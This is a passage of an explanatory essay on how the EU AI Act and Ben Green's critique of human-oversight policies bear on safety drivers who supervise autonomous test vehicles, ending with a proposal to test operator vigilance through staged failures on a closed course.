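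However, the rule does not directly protect a safety driver, because Article 2(2) exempts AI systems covered by the EU's motor-vehicle legislation from most of the Act, including Article 26. When the European Commission writes vehicle rules for AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as designing a system so that a human can oversee it effectively. Those requirements do not include the deployer's duty to provide a competent overseer with real authority.

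The EU AI Act could apply to the camera that monitors the safety driver. The Act classifies some AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, so Article 26(2) might require the manager who reviews the camera's alerts to have competence, training and authority. Europe could then regulate how the driver is monitored more closely than how she monitors the car. The Article 26(2) duty takes effect for such systems on 2 December 2027, after an amendment postponed it from August 2026.

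Even a duty that covered vehicles might give false reassurance. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, so requiring it can legitimise a flawed system and let its makers and users shift responsibility to the person at the controls.

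Ben Green was writing about government decisions, and test driving differs because safety drivers do prevent collisions, as Google's early record in California suggests, and a road test without them would often be more dangerous. But his warning applies to a company that cites the driver as its safeguard and has never measured what she can do. He proposes requiring agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. A test company could do this by staging failures on a closed course, including some in the last hour of a full shift, without telling its operators when to expect them. If many rested, trained operators miss the same failure, the company should change the job before it sends anyone to do it on a public road.
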